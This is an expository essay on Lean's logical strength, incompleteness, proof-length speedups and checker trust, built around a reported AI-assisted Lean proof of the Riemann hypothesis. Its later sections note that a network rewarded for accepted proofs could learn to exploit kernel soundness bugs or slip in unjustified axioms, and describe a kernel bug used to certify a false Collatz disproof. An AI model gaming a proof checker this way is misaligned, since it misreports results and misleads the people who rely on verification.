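Lean's axioms are stronger than ZFC, the standard set theory. The difference involves inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the sets one can build below them already satisfy all of ZFC's axioms. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites Mario Carneiro's 2019 proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC∞ is. Here ZFC∞ means ZFC plus, for every n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals.

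Two systems can be equally safe from contradiction and still prove different theorems. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". That theory is consistent if ZFC is, but nobody would trust its theorems. Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove a stronger result, that Lean and ZFC∞ have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts ZFC∞ should then accept a Lean proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes differing by 2, or a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lagarias's form.

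*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves in about 2,000 lines of Lean that ZF is consistent. The proof assumes only that every statement is either true or false, which Lean's standard axioms imply. Reshetnikov's 215-state machine halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF. Someone who also verified the machine's instructions in Lean could therefore prove that the machine never halts and that the ReLU network whose safety depends on it is safe, neither of which ZF can prove.

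But if Lean's theory is consistent, Lean cannot prove the corresponding claim about a machine that searches that theory for a contradiction. Lean can prove for each particular n that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent, but it cannot prove the single sentence that this holds for every n, because that sentence implies the consistency of ZFC∞, which ZFC∞ cannot prove.

Lean also leaves open the continuum hypothesis, the statement that every infinite set of real numbers can be matched one-to-one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. It does not concern programs or consistency. Gödel showed in 1938 how to construct a model of set theory in which the hypothesis is true, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 how to construct one in which it is false. In *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing*, Gunther, Pagano and colleagues checked constructions of both kinds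 by computer, starting from a model of ZFC. Gödel's and Cohen's methods can both preserve inaccessible cardinals, so ZFC∞ does not settle the hypothesis either. Carneiro showed in 2019 that a proof or refutation in Lean would translate into one in ZFC∞, so if ZFC∞ is consistent, no network will find one in Lean.

### Same network, different checker

Some questions can be settled with one checker but not with another. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a famous example in 1977. It uses the following definition. A finite set of positive whole numbers is large if the number of members is at least as great as the smallest member. The set {3, 7, 12} is large because it has three members and the smallest is 3, but {4, 7, 12} is not.

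We can colour each pair of numbers from 1 to N red or blue. If N is big enough, every such colouring has a large set of at least ten numbers whose pairs are all the same colour. The Paris–Harrington statement extends this to any number of colours, any minimum size in place of ten, and groups of any fixed size in place of pairs.

The usual proof is by contradiction and uses infinite sets. If no N were big enough, one could combine the bad colourings of longer and longer stretches of numbers into a colouring of all whole numbers. But Frank Ramsey proved that every such colouring has an infinite set whose groups all have the same colour, and the beginning of that set would be large. Lean's axioms allow this proof.

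Peano arithmetic can prove each individual case by checking every colouring for a suitable N, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove the general statement. As the groups get bigger, the required N eventually exceeds any function that Peano arithmetic can prove always returns an answer. A network attached to a checker for Peano arithmetic would therefore never get the general statement certified. The same network could get it certified if the developer replaced the checker with Lean.

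### Proposing an axiom

A network attached to Lean can output the conjecture that Lean's theory is consistent and an English argument for it, just as a model can print the Gödel sentence for ZF. It can also use Lean to verify conditional results, such as that some theorem follows from the continuum hypothesis.

A network can even add an axiom in one line of Lean, so it could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and "prove" it on the next line. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Three are standard: a form of the axiom of choice, a rule that equivalent statements are equal, and a rule that equivalent objects can be treated as equal. A theorem that depends on any other axiom is only as trustworthy as that axiom. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems in Alpöge's code depend only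 on the standard three, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The most obvious new axiom is that the current system is consistent. Let L be Lean's theory. We can add "L is consistent" to get L₁, then add "L₁ is consistent" to get L₂, and so on. We can then combine the axioms from all the finite steps and continue from there. If L is sound, so is every theory in this series, and each proves something that the earlier ones cannot.

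Turing studied such series in 1939, starting from ordinary arithmetic. He proved that for every true sentence of the form "this search never succeeds", some series reaches a theory that proves it. Solomon Feferman extended this result in 1962 to all true sentences of arithmetic by adding a stronger axiom at each step, roughly that everything the previous theory proves is true.

A simpler example shows why this doesn't get around incompleteness. Let U be a theory that contains Peano's axioms and, if a certain search ever succeeds, also the axiom 0 = 1. If the search never succeeds, U is just Peano arithmetic described in an odd way. The axiom "U is consistent" immediately implies that the search never succeeds, but to know that this axiom is true, we would already have to know whether the search succeeds. In Turing's series, the answer is similarly hidden in the description of a pooled theory.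 No program can list all the legitimate descriptions and no others.

So someone or something has to judge each new axiom. If a program does this by a fixed rule, the result is another formal system with the same limit. A network may approve a false axiom, and a single axiom that contradicts the others would let it prove any statement.

Mathematicians can also be wrong about whether a system is consistent, despite the hopes Lucas and Penrose had for human insight. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, allowed a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that this leads to a contradiction. Lean avoids the contradiction by arranging its types in levels.

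### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

Stronger axioms can also enormously shorten the proofs of some theorems that the checker can already prove, a result Gödel announced in 1936. Let F be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and consider the sentence "F has no proof of this sentence with at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If F had a proof that short, F would also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts the sentence. Since F is consistent, it has no such proof, and the sentence is true.

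F can prove the sentence by checking that no string of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of it. But any proof of it in F must have more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If we add the axiom "F is consistent", the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of manageable length.

Adding an axiom can shorten proofs by more than any computable limit. Suppose F neither proves nor disproves a sentence A, and we add A as an axiom. For any sentence S, the stronger system has a very short proof of "A or S". If a program could calculate a limit on the length of F's shortest proof whenever F also proves "A or S", we could find out whether F proves it by trying every proof up to that length. But F proves "A or S" exactly when F with the added axiom "not A" proves S. That system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, so no program can decide what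 it proves. Therefore, for any computable limit, F proves some sentence "A or S" only with proofs longer than that limit.

A network could run into this limit in practice, since it could never write out a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, even though the kernel would accept it. The sentence above was constructed only to illustrate the limit, and it is unclear whether the limit affects many theorems that mathematicians care about.

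The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence of such an effect. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Sernau and colleagues' version is more than 200 times shorter than the original but uses the same three axioms. They removed redundant steps and replaced some arguments with new ones. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while the shorter version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one.

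### Trusting the checker

Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), describes these guarantees as "relative to set theory". This qualification is unavoidable because a guarantee that a checker for all of Lean never accepts a false proof implies that Lean's theory is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, such a guarantee has to rest on assumptions that Lean's theory cannot prove.

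Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in ZFC∞, and programming errors are a more pressing worry. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. While the bug lasted, the system the kernel actually implemented was inconsistent.

Ramana Kumar had used the bug to produce, with AI assistance, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. The developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says they released a fix an hour after receiving the report. A network rewarded for accepted proofs could also learn to exploit such bugs. *The Lean Language Reference* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in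 the same category as deliberately malicious ones.

The main protection is to run several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the July bug, but it had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The developers have since fixed nanoda's bug too. Independent kernels make it much less likely, but not impossible, that a false proof gets through.

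The checkers for the Riemann hypothesis proof included Lean's own kernel, nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and several others. They ran on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but a valid proof could also establish the wrong statement.

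*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody had adjusted the statement to make the proof easier. Small details matter in such a statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there and excludes that point from its statement of the hypothesis. If the assigned value had been 0 and the statement had not excluded the point, the formal version of the hypothesis would have been false.

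The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Specialists in number theory and Lean had already reviewed the statement. A kernel could not have done that review, because it checks a proof against a formal statement and cannot check whether the statement matches Riemann's conjecture.
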